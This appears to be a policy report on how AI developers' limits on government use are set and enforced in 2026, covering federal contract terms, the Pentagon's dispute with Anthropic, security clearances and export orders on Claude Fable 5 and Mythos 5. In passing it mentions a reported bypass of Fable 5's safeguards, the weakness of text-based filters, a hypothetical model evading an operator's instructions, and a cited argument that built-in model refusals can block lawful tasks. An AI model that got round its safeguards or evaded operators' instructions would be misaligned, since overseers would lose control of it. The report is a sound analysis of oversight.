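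GSA's notice terms can also help safety governance. A contractor has seven days to report any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails. A developer that relaxes its safeguards to keep up with a competitor would have to tell a large customer, and directors could ask to see the notice.

Hegseth's Pentagon memo calls for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". A developer that wants more time to test a model in military settings may therefore lose the contract to a faster competitor. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

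Audit terms let the government judge a model for itself. Under the final clause, GSA can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The March draft would have let agencies keep their tests and methods secret, so a company could have failed a test without learning what was in it. In June GSA agreed to explain enough of its reasoning for a supplier to fix the problem before GSA terminates the contract for cause. If the agency shares its test results, the company's board gets evidence that does not come from its own managers.

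The government's power to stop using a model has grown. The June draft let an agency suspend use until the supplier had fixed a performance problem, but the final text allows suspension "at any time", as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. GSA did set a limit of 25% of the order's value on what a supplier can owe for removing its system after a termination for cause. No company body can veto a suspension or a termination for convenience, but the board can protect the company by not letting the business depend on the contract.

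Many agencies get AI models through a reseller, cloud provider or software company such as Palantir, which holds the contract. The March draft made that contractor responsible for the developer's compliance. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for an AI provider whose standard online terms it could not negotiate.

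The final clause requires contractors to pass the terms on to subcontractors, but only those that handle government data in designing, developing, deploying or running the model. A developer that does this work can be bound by terms another company negotiated. To keep control, its legal team would have to review its partners' government contracts as well as its own, or forbid partners to accept certain terms for its models.

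### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

Claude was used in classified work well before the dispute. Anthropic had partnered with Palantir in late 2024 to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. After Hegseth's January memo, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to all except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

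Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February 2026. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove necessary for national defence. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

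Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told CBS News that the department had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic replied that the proposed wording would let the military set the safeguards aside at will.

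Even if neither side wanted these uses, they could not agree on a sentence forbidding them because "lawful" allowed more than Anthropic would accept. No statute bans buying commercial data about Americans in bulk. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of some systems, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. The department can also rewrite its own directive. An exception in the contract would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to remove it, and Anthropic would have had a say in what it meant in borderline cases.

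The department had good reasons to resist that. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a state should keep authority over the rules, versions, records and final approval of any military decision that AI supports. They describe how a supplier can erode this authority without meaning any harm, by building refusals into a model, changing the model in an update, or threatening to withdraw a service the military relies on. A commander who discovers in a crisis that the software will not perform a lawful task has lost a choice that the law gives to the military.

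This is a strong argument against depending on one supplier, but a weaker one for removing every supplier's limits. Wei and Shu themselves propose making models replaceable, with a state-owned layer of software that sends each task to a suitable model and keeps the records. With such a system, the Pentagon could have left Anthropic's exceptions in place and given the tasks they excluded to another model. Hegseth's memo also ordered officials to buy AI in replaceable parts. Wei and Shu did not test their design, so it is unclear how quickly the military could switch models during an operation.

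On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February to accept the government's terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the reported demand as an ultimatum to permit use for "all lawful purposes". Officials threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that officials were treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second. Anthropic refused, and that Friday the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Hegseth also announced the supply chain risk designation, which Anthropic later challenged in court.

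### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work that same night. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two are close to Anthropic's exceptions, so readers could reasonably wonder why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI after refusing Anthropic's.

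Under the published wording, the department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", and the limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's rules therefore determine what that limit covers, which is roughly what Michael had offered Anthropic. OpenAI said that the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. However, the existing directive does not rule out autonomous weapons.

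Critics also noticed that the surveillance wording did not clearly cover data the government buys. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had rushed the announcement and that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published a revision that forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal information bought from commercial sources. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

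The revision addresses the example Amodei had used, and OpenAI obtained it through public pressure within days of signing. It shows that the Pentagon would accept some form of specific limit on surveillance. The words "intentional" and "deliberate" are still open to dispute, because an analyst may collect data about Americans in bulk while looking for someone else.

xAI agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline, according to Axios, and has published no exceptions of its own. Google had already withdrawn a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, in February 2025. It reportedly signed its own classified agreement in April 2026. The Information reported that the contract permits any lawful government purpose and that both sides agree the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons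 without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

If those reports are accurate, Google's limits are closer to a shared statement of intent than to an exception the company could enforce. Any ranking of the agreements is uncertain, because OpenAI released only extracts from its contract and Google and xAI have disclosed far less.

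### Three ways to keep a limit

Anthropic sought a contract exception, while OpenAI relied more on safeguards that its own staff run. Developers can also rely on the usage policy that applies to their other customers.

| Way to keep a limit | Who can remove it | How the company can detect a breach | What it can do about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract exception | Both sides together, in writing | Reports from the customer, a partner or the press | Bring a claim, or end the agreement if the terms allow |
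| Usage policy | The company alone, and any contract that overrides it | Monitoring, where the company has access | Suspend the user, if the contract permits it |
| Technical safeguards | The company, unless the contract gives the customer a say | Requests that its filters block or flag | Block the request and adjust the filter |

A usage policy is the easiest limit for an AI company to write and the weakest against a government. Executives can revise it without the customer's consent, which is useful when they find a new danger, but this also gives a government little reason to treat it as binding. The General Services Administration and the Pentagon have tried to write contracts that override such policies.

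An exception in a contract holds until both sides agree to change it, but it is hard to enforce. A developer may not learn for months that the government has breached it, and under standard federal terms the developer would have to keep supplying the model while it pursued a claim. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government broke the terms, a right that ordinary federal contractors lack.

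Technical safeguards apply when a model is used. OpenAI said that it would supply its models only through the cloud and would not install them on devices in the field, such as drones. It also said that it would keep control of the filters and involve staff with security clearances. According to The Atlantic, Anthropic had considered a similar arrangement for Claude but doubted that it would be enough, because a model in a distant data centre can still direct drones over a network.

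Filters are also limited because they assess a request by its text. A request to summarise recent activity at a building may look the same whether the user is writing a report or choosing a target. The strength of a technical safeguard further depends on the terms of the contract. If Google must adjust its filters at the government's request, as reported, its staff operate the filters but the government can decide how strict they are.

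A company that wants a limit to last would do best to combine a precise contract exception with filters it controls. The exception establishes what the customer may not do, and the filters give the company some chance of noticing violations. With both in place, a usage policy adds little to the limits on that customer, though it still tells the public and the company's employees what to expect.

### Who approved the agreements

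The public record of these decisions consists mostly of statements by chief executives. Amodei announced Anthropic's refusal in a personal statement that mentions neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could have replaced any directors who gave in, but there is no public evidence that they had to consider doing so.

Altman announced OpenAI's agreement, but it is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract. The committee can halt releases, but that power may not cover providing an existing model to a new customer. If it does not, OpenAI could put a powerful model into military use without a decision by the committee. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 and said that the company had rushed the announcement before defining its guardrails. She called this "a governance concern first and foremost".

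Google and xAI have not said publicly who approved their agreements either. Directors at any of the four companies may have debated the terms at length in private, but an investor or official cannot assume that they did.

### Seeing how the customer uses the model

A limit on use does little if the company cannot tell whether the customer is following it. Palantir's Maven system, which helps US forces process intelligence and select targets, reportedly ran Claude during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the day after the talks collapsed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir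 says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If a human approved the target, the strike was probably outside Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons, whatever Claude contributed. But the exception loses much of its purpose if the officer had only seconds to check a recommendation. Anthropic would need to know how long the officer took and what other evidence was available, neither of which would appear in the model's output.

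Two things kept Anthropic from having that knowledge. Palantir ran the system, so Anthropic supplied Palantir rather than the military directly. The work was also secret, and a military has sound reasons not to tell a software company how it chooses targets. A developer with a full view of operations would attract foreign spies, and it could use what it saw to interfere with decisions that belong to the state.

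Civilian contracts can also limit what the developer can see. GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling, with human review of government data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The final clause lets service providers see the data only as needed to perform the contract, and it is unclear whether checking for breaches of a usage policy would qualify. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the clause's requirement that the model keep a record of its steps for the government. The agency can use that record to trace what the model did, but the developer has no general right to see it.

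OpenAI's cleared staff may see more than Anthropic could through Palantir, because OpenAI runs its own filters and supplies the department directly. But they would see only requests and answers, and would have to rely on the department to tell them what its officers did next.

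## What classified work requires of owners, directors and staff

A US company needs a facility clearance before its staff can work with classified information. The clearance is the government's finding that the company may hold such information. Before granting it, officials look at who owns and runs the company and who could put pressure on it. A developer that wants classified work may have to change its board or its investors' rights. The people who oversee its safety policies may also be unable to see how the customer uses its models.

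### How a company gets a clearance

Under the industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, a company cannot apply for its own clearance (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a contract or a bid.

The company must be organised under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It must name a senior management official, who is accountable for the whole operation, a facility security officer and an official to run its insider-threat programme. These officials must normally be US citizens, and each needs a personal clearance at the level the company is seeking. The senior management official is usually the chief executive, so the government usually has to be willing to clear the company's chief executive.

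The company also lists anyone else who owns most of its stock or can influence its management, even indirectly. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most clearances, decides whether these people need clearances too. If DCSA lets the company exclude someone instead, the board must pass a resolution using wording in the eCFR. The resolution certifies that the person will not have access to classified information and holds no position from which they could "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts".

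Next, the company discloses its foreign ties on a form called the SF 328. Mondaq's *DOD Extends Foreign Ownership, Control, Or Influence Disclosure Requirements To Unclassified Contracts* (2026) quotes the form's question about foreign persons who own 5% or more of any class of stock. The company may therefore have to disclose a foreign investor with a small overall stake if that investor holds a large part of a small share class. Other questions cover foreign directors, debts and income.

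DCSA uses the answers to decide whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct or decide company matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. DCSA also considers how sensitive the information is, whether a foreign government owns part of the company, and any record of espionage against the United States. A company under FOCI cannot get a clearance until it has adopted measures that satisfy DCSA, though a company that already has a clearance can often keep it while it negotiates those measures in good faith.

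DCSA can revoke a clearance if the company cannot or will not follow the rules. It can also invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from bidding for new classified work and lets it continue existing work only if the customer agrees. DCSA can end the clearance of a company that no longer needs classified information. If an agency cancels a developer's only classified contract, the developer may therefore lose its clearance too, and would need another sponsor to regain it.

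### Measures for foreign owners

The table lists the rule's options for limiting a foreign owner's influence, from least to most restrictive. It draws on the rule and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Measure | When DCSA may use it | Who sits on the board | What DCSA approves | What the foreign owner may no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot elect a director | The existing directors | The resolution, which the board certifies again each year | Have access to the company's classified information |
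| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | The owner's director, cleared company officers and at least one cleared outside director | The agreement and the outside director | Have that access, or take part in overseeing classified work |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | One or two directors for the owner, one or two cleared officers and three cleared outside directors | The agreement and the outside directors | Hold a majority of the board |
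| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner controls the company | Three cleared US citizens and any directors they elect | The agreement and the three citizens | Vote its shares or manage the business |

Outside directors must have no earlier ties to the company or its foreign owner. Under either kind of security agreement, they and the cleared officers on the board form a government security committee, which oversees classified and export-controlled matters. A company under a special security agreement may need a separate government finding that giving it top secret or similarly restricted information would not harm the national interest.

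A proxy agreement takes away most of a foreign owner's usual control over the company. The three proxy holders vote the owner's shares and can run the company without the owner's consent, except that the owner must approve a merger, a bankruptcy filing, the sale of most assets and a few other major steps. A voting trust works nearly the same way but also transfers legal title to the shares. Under either arrangement, the company can do the most secret work without the extra finding. Special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts all expire after five years.

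Foreign influence can also come from a loan or a large customer. DCSA may then ask a company to change the contract, pay off the debt or earn less of its income abroad. A developer that relies on a foreign state for data centres could face such requests even if that state owns none of its shares.

### Reviews of foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can impose similar conditions on companies that do no government work. It reviews deals that would give a foreign investor control of a US business. It can also review smaller stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor would get a board seat, non-public technical information or a role in important decisions.

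When the committee finds a risk, it can require the investor and the company to sign an agreement as a condition of approval. Such agreements may restrict access to sites and data, and may require government-approved directors or security officers, as well as outside auditors. The committee can fine those who break an agreement, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy shares in the chip company Cerebras, and the two companies notified CFIUS. During the review, they changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the deal, after a delay that had held up its stock market listing.

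A company can end FOCI measures by giving up classified work, but it would still be bound by any CFIUS agreement. The two reviews are also separate, so DCSA may require a company to change its board before granting a clearance, even if CFIUS has approved the investment.

### An example: a state fund with 12% and a board seat

Suppose an American AI developer has seven directors. A trust with a safety mission elects four of them, and ordinary stockholders elect two. A foreign state's investment fund, which holds 12% of the shares, appoints the seventh. An intelligence agency wants to use the developer's model on a classified network, so it sponsors the company for a clearance.

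The developer must disclose the fund's stake and its director. A board resolution will not be enough because the fund has a board seat. If the fund has no veto or other special rights, DCSA will probably propose a security control agreement. DCSA's example for that measure is a Danish corporation with 25% of the votes and a right to a board seat.

The developer now needs an outside director whom DCSA approves. If the developer adds an eighth seat for this director, the trust elects only four of eight directors and loses its majority. If the outside director takes one of the trust's seats, the trust can still fill four seats but needs DCSA's approval for one of them. The trust would do better if the outside director replaced one of the stockholders' two directors, or if the board grew to nine and the trust filled the other new seat. The developer should settle this before it looks for a sponsor,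 because it will have less room to bargain once a contract is waiting.

The fund's director could still vote on budgets and acquisitions but would have to leave when the board discussed classified work. If the fund gave up its seat, a board resolution might be enough, and the trust would keep its majority.

DCSA could impose much stricter terms if the fund could veto the budget or had lent the developer billions for a data centre. It might then decide that the fund effectively controlled the company, and require a special security agreement with three outside directors. It would also consider the fund's country, and might accept terms for a fund from a close ally that it would refuse for one from a state known for spying on US companies.

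CFIUS might also review the investment because of the board seat. State-owned investors usually have to notify the committee before buying 25% or more of a sensitive business, and a 12% stake is below that threshold. Notice could still be compulsory if the developer would need an export licence to share its technology with the fund.

### Larger unclassified defence contracts

DCSA has traditionally reviewed foreign influence only at companies that need access to classified information. On 7 May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending these reviews to unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million (Federal Register, 2026). Under the proposal, contracting officers could not award or modify a contract, or exercise an option, unless DCSA's database listed the company as eligible. A company would have 90 days to carry out any measures the department required.

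The proposal is not yet final. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) forecast a final rule later in the year, but Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal after the comment period closed on 6 July. The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies. The estimate is rough because the department started with the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year, then assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per bidder.

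AI developers may escape the rule because it would generally exempt commercial products and services. A senior official could still apply it to a commercial purchase that put sensitive data, systems or processes at risk, which might include buying an AI model for a military network. The department has not yet named that official. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reported complaints that the exemption was unclear. The rule would amend the regulations for ordinary defence contracts, so it would not directly cover other transaction agreements such as Anthropic's.

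If the rule applied to a developer, a funding round could delay its government work. The company would have three business days to report a change that might put it under FOCI, and an unresolved review could hold up the next contract option. National Law Review's *Defense Contractors Face Expansion of National Security Disclosure and Mitigation Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify which measures uncleared companies would have to accept. These companies might need only a board resolution, or they might have to restructure their boards to do unclassified work.

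### What is public about the developers

The security rule forbids companies to use their clearances for advertising, so little information about them is public. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March in its suit over the government's treatment of the company, described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems. Anthropic also told the court that its staff still had the security clearances they needed for classified work. Anthropic therefore probably has a facility clearance, but some of its staff could have worked under a partner's.

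OpenAI has its own security programme. Its job advertisement *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* refers to the industrial security rule, classified facilities and projects for "OpenAI Public Sector". The Pentagon named OpenAI Public Sector LLC as the recipient of its 2025 agreement. Google also has a subsidiary for US government customers, Google Public Sector. Neither company has published the security agreements, if any, that cover its subsidiary.

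Even a controlling owner can lack access to some of his company's government work. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has launched classified satellites for years. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Elon Musk had a top secret clearance but no access to some of SpaceX's most sensitive programmes, and that the company's lawyers had advised against seeking it.

Several developers have foreign investors large enough to raise questions. GIC, Singapore's state fund, co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, put its stake in OpenAI at about 11% at the end of 2025. GIC's role in the round does not show how much of Anthropic it owns, and neither investment alone shows whether the investor has special rights, which would matter most to DCSA.

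Anthropic's share structure probably makes a problem with foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) less likely, because the Trust and the founders can keep a foreign stockholder from choosing any director. IBTimes Australia notes that the strategic partners' non-voting shares generally convert to voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. A foreign buyer could gain votes that the seller never had, but still too few to choose a director if the Trust and the founders opposed it.

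Anthropic has also brought in people with security experience. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) treats his appointment as a sign that the company and the security establishment are merging. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while Fontaine was a trustee, so his appointment did not make the company compliant. In August 2025 Anthropic set up an 11-member advisory council that includes a former senator and former intelligence officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* (2025). The council advises on government uses but does not elect directors.

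None of this shows who has a clearance. A former official can lose access when they leave government, and someone with a current clearance is allowed to see only the information a task requires.

### Safety overseers without clearances

Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee do not need security clearances for most of the work these bodies were set up to do. They can read the results of a model's ordinary safety tests and the unclassified terms of a contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about unclassified terms, and its trustees could have followed it through press coverage.

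Without clearances, however, they cannot check what happens after the customer starts using the model. They could not read a classified report that the model had misidentified a target or evaded an operator's instructions. If the public version had the same fault, the people with the power to halt it might not learn of the evidence.

A trustee who helps choose most of the directors has indirect influence over management, so DCSA could reasonably expect the company either to get that trustee cleared or to exclude them. To exclude a trustee, the board would have to pass a resolution certifying that the trustee could not adversely affect the company's policies on classified contracts. But a safety overseer is supposed to be able to stop a dangerous use, and the customer may well regard stopping it as an adverse effect. The company could answer that the rule is meant to prevent leaks and sabotage.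 How DCSA has treated Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's committee is not publicly known.

One solution is to give some overseers security clearances. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Paul Nakasone, who once led the National Security Agency, has served on OpenAI's safety committee and would be an obvious candidate for access. At Anthropic, a trustee with Fontaine's background could fill the same role. A cleared overseer with access to the right records could check whether the customer had kept its promises.

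Overseers who need a clearance to learn about classified work would lose some independence. The government decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it, so an overseer might hesitate to anger the agency that provides the access. Former officials whose other work requires a clearance have the most to lose. The government also prefers US citizens whose backgrounds it can easily check, which would exclude some of the people best placed to question its plans.

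A cleared overseer also cannot share classified evidence with uncleared colleagues. If only one of five trustees had access, that trustee could tell the others that something was wrong but perhaps not what it was. The others would have to act on that trustee's word or do nothing. If they replaced a director, they might be unable to explain the decision to stockholders. Clearing two trustees with different backgrounds would at least let them test each other's judgement.

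OpenAI's researchers with security clearances are less independent than members of its safety committee, because they work for managers who want the contract to succeed. They need a way to raise a concern with someone who is cleared and able to act on it. OpenAI has not said whether any committee member can receive such a report.

The government has good reason to keep the number of cleared people small, since each of them could leak a secret or become a target for foreign intelligence services. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees already oversee classified work, but they mainly check whether officials have obeyed the law and spent money properly. They have no duty to enforce a developer's safety framework, so they cannot fully replace the developer's own overseers.

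### When security and safety committees disagree

A government security committee could also conflict with the body that protects the company's mission. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* expects outside directors to serve the company's best interests in ways consistent with US national security. A safety committee or trust has to consider the company's stated mission, which may extend to people in other countries.

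A company's safety and security committees might disagree about who can test a model. The safety committee could want a foreign government's AI institute to look for dangerous capabilities before release. If US export rules covered the model, the security committee would have to oversee that access and might oppose it. The committees might also disagree about whether to withdraw a faulty model that a classified system relied on.

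The security committee would probably win a dispute over access to information, because the company could lose its clearance if it broke a FOCI agreement. The committee has a weaker claim to decide whether the company should do classified work at all, because the agreement exists to protect secrets from foreign owners and does not oblige the company to seek another contract. The board could still decide to stop doing classified work, subject to existing contracts.

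This conflict is likely only at a company with substantial foreign ownership, since other companies do not need a government security committee. It would be most serious under a special security agreement, where three outside directors could have the deciding votes on the board. There is no public case of such a committee overruling an AI developer's safety body.

A developer can try to contain the conflict by putting its classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared directors. DCSA assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately and may let the subsidiary exclude the parent from classified information. This leaves the parent's board and trust unchanged, but they see less of the model's most sensitive uses. The parent could still refuse to supply the subsidiary with new models, though its directors might have to decide without knowing how the customer had used the old ones.

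## What licences to export or release a model require

A developer can keep officials from vetting its board by turning down classified work, but it cannot avoid export law, because it has customers abroad and employees from other countries. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used that law against two of Anthropic's models three days after their launch, although no federal statute required developers to get approval before releasing a model.

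### Export licences and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS usually consults the Defense, State and Energy departments before it decides. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for a decision, not counting time officials spend waiting for more information. Licences often come with conditions, such as regular reports on who is using the goods. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice.

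If BIS plans to refuse a licence, it must give reasons and allow the applicant 20 days to respond. The applicant can then appeal to the under secretary who runs the agency. A refusal is harder to challenge in court than most federal agency decisions, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual rules on judicial review. A company can argue that BIS exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, but not simply that its decision was unreasonable.

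If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons. A chip designer in California may therefore need a licence before letting a Chinese engineer on a work visa open a file, even if the file stays on the company's own server.

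Using software over the internet had not counted as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014, which companies had relied on for years, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Someone who sends a question to a model in a data centre receives an answer but not the source code or the weights. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the agency lacked it.

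### Letters to a single company

BIS normally controls a new item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for a named item because of an unacceptable risk of dangerous use. The letter can take effect on receipt, with no chance for public comment, and it does not bind competitors with similar products.

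Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, received such a letter in August 2022 about selling its most advanced chips to China and Russia. BIS published a general rule about six weeks later. The letter stopped these sales in the meantime, which is a good reason for having this power. Nvidia later agreed to pay the government part of its revenue from some Chinese sales in return for licences. Nvidia could still sell the same chips in most of the world, whereas Anthropic's letter had no such geographical limit.

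### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

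Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

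The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A billing address shows where customers live but not their citizenship, and a single business account may serve employees from dozens of countries. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Because customers' software might call the disabled models automatically, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to trace every such connection and find out which foreign employees could use it.

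The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds: its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses new. BIS had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and had never used the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

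Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It also argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, recalling models over a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for doing so.

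On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The letter made no such exception for Fable 5, so any foreign researchers on Anthropic's safety teams still could not work on the model whose safeguards worried the government. Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

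The published technical evidence suggests that the bypass was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the Amazon report contained one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tried could produce it too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

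Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make the bypass look trivial. The model could help attackers break into banks or power grids, and the government had to act before anyone knew how far the technique could go. A short pause for testing was reasonable given that uncertainty. An order with no end date and no published test that the company could pass to have it lifted is harder to justify.

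### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's withdrawal letter named the promises he had received. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the two models, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models". Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

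- It will give government testers early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will investigate serious bypasses and misuse quickly, tell the government about them and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will create teams and set aside computing capacity for joint research on the government's priorities.
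- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

These promises cover future models and have no published end date, so they were meant to outlast the licence requirement. The government can also enforce them without a contract. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The second condition is broad, so Anthropic could keep every promise and still face a new licence requirement.

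The threat depends on the Commerce Department's legal power to carry it out. If a court decided that remote access to a model is not an export, the department could not easily shut down a cloud service this way again. The withdrawal made such a ruling less likely, because the government could argue that the customer's lawsuit was moot. Anthropic might have kept some of the commitments anyway, since it had been giving government testers early access for nearly two years. Keeping them will be harder when Anthropic wants to release a model and the Commerce Department asks it to wait.

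### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar decision in the same month, though the government published no order. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and postponed the full public launch. It called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to such a process becoming the default. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that the government should not pick the customers.

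OpenAI announced the limited release two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models overnight. Its executives must have known that the same could happen to them, even though a request is formally easier to refuse than an order. They may also have agreed with the government about the risk, so OpenAI's choice does not show how much the threat of a letter mattered. An informal request leaves no decision that the company or its customers could appeal.

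### How release decisions moved

A developer's own staff normally decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, when to release it and who may use it. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer made the final decision after reviewing test results, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises management, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

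In June Anthropic began negotiating all three decisions with the government. It redesigned its safeguards while working with officials, who also decided which organisations could use Mythos 5 first. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the company had already released the model under its own procedures.

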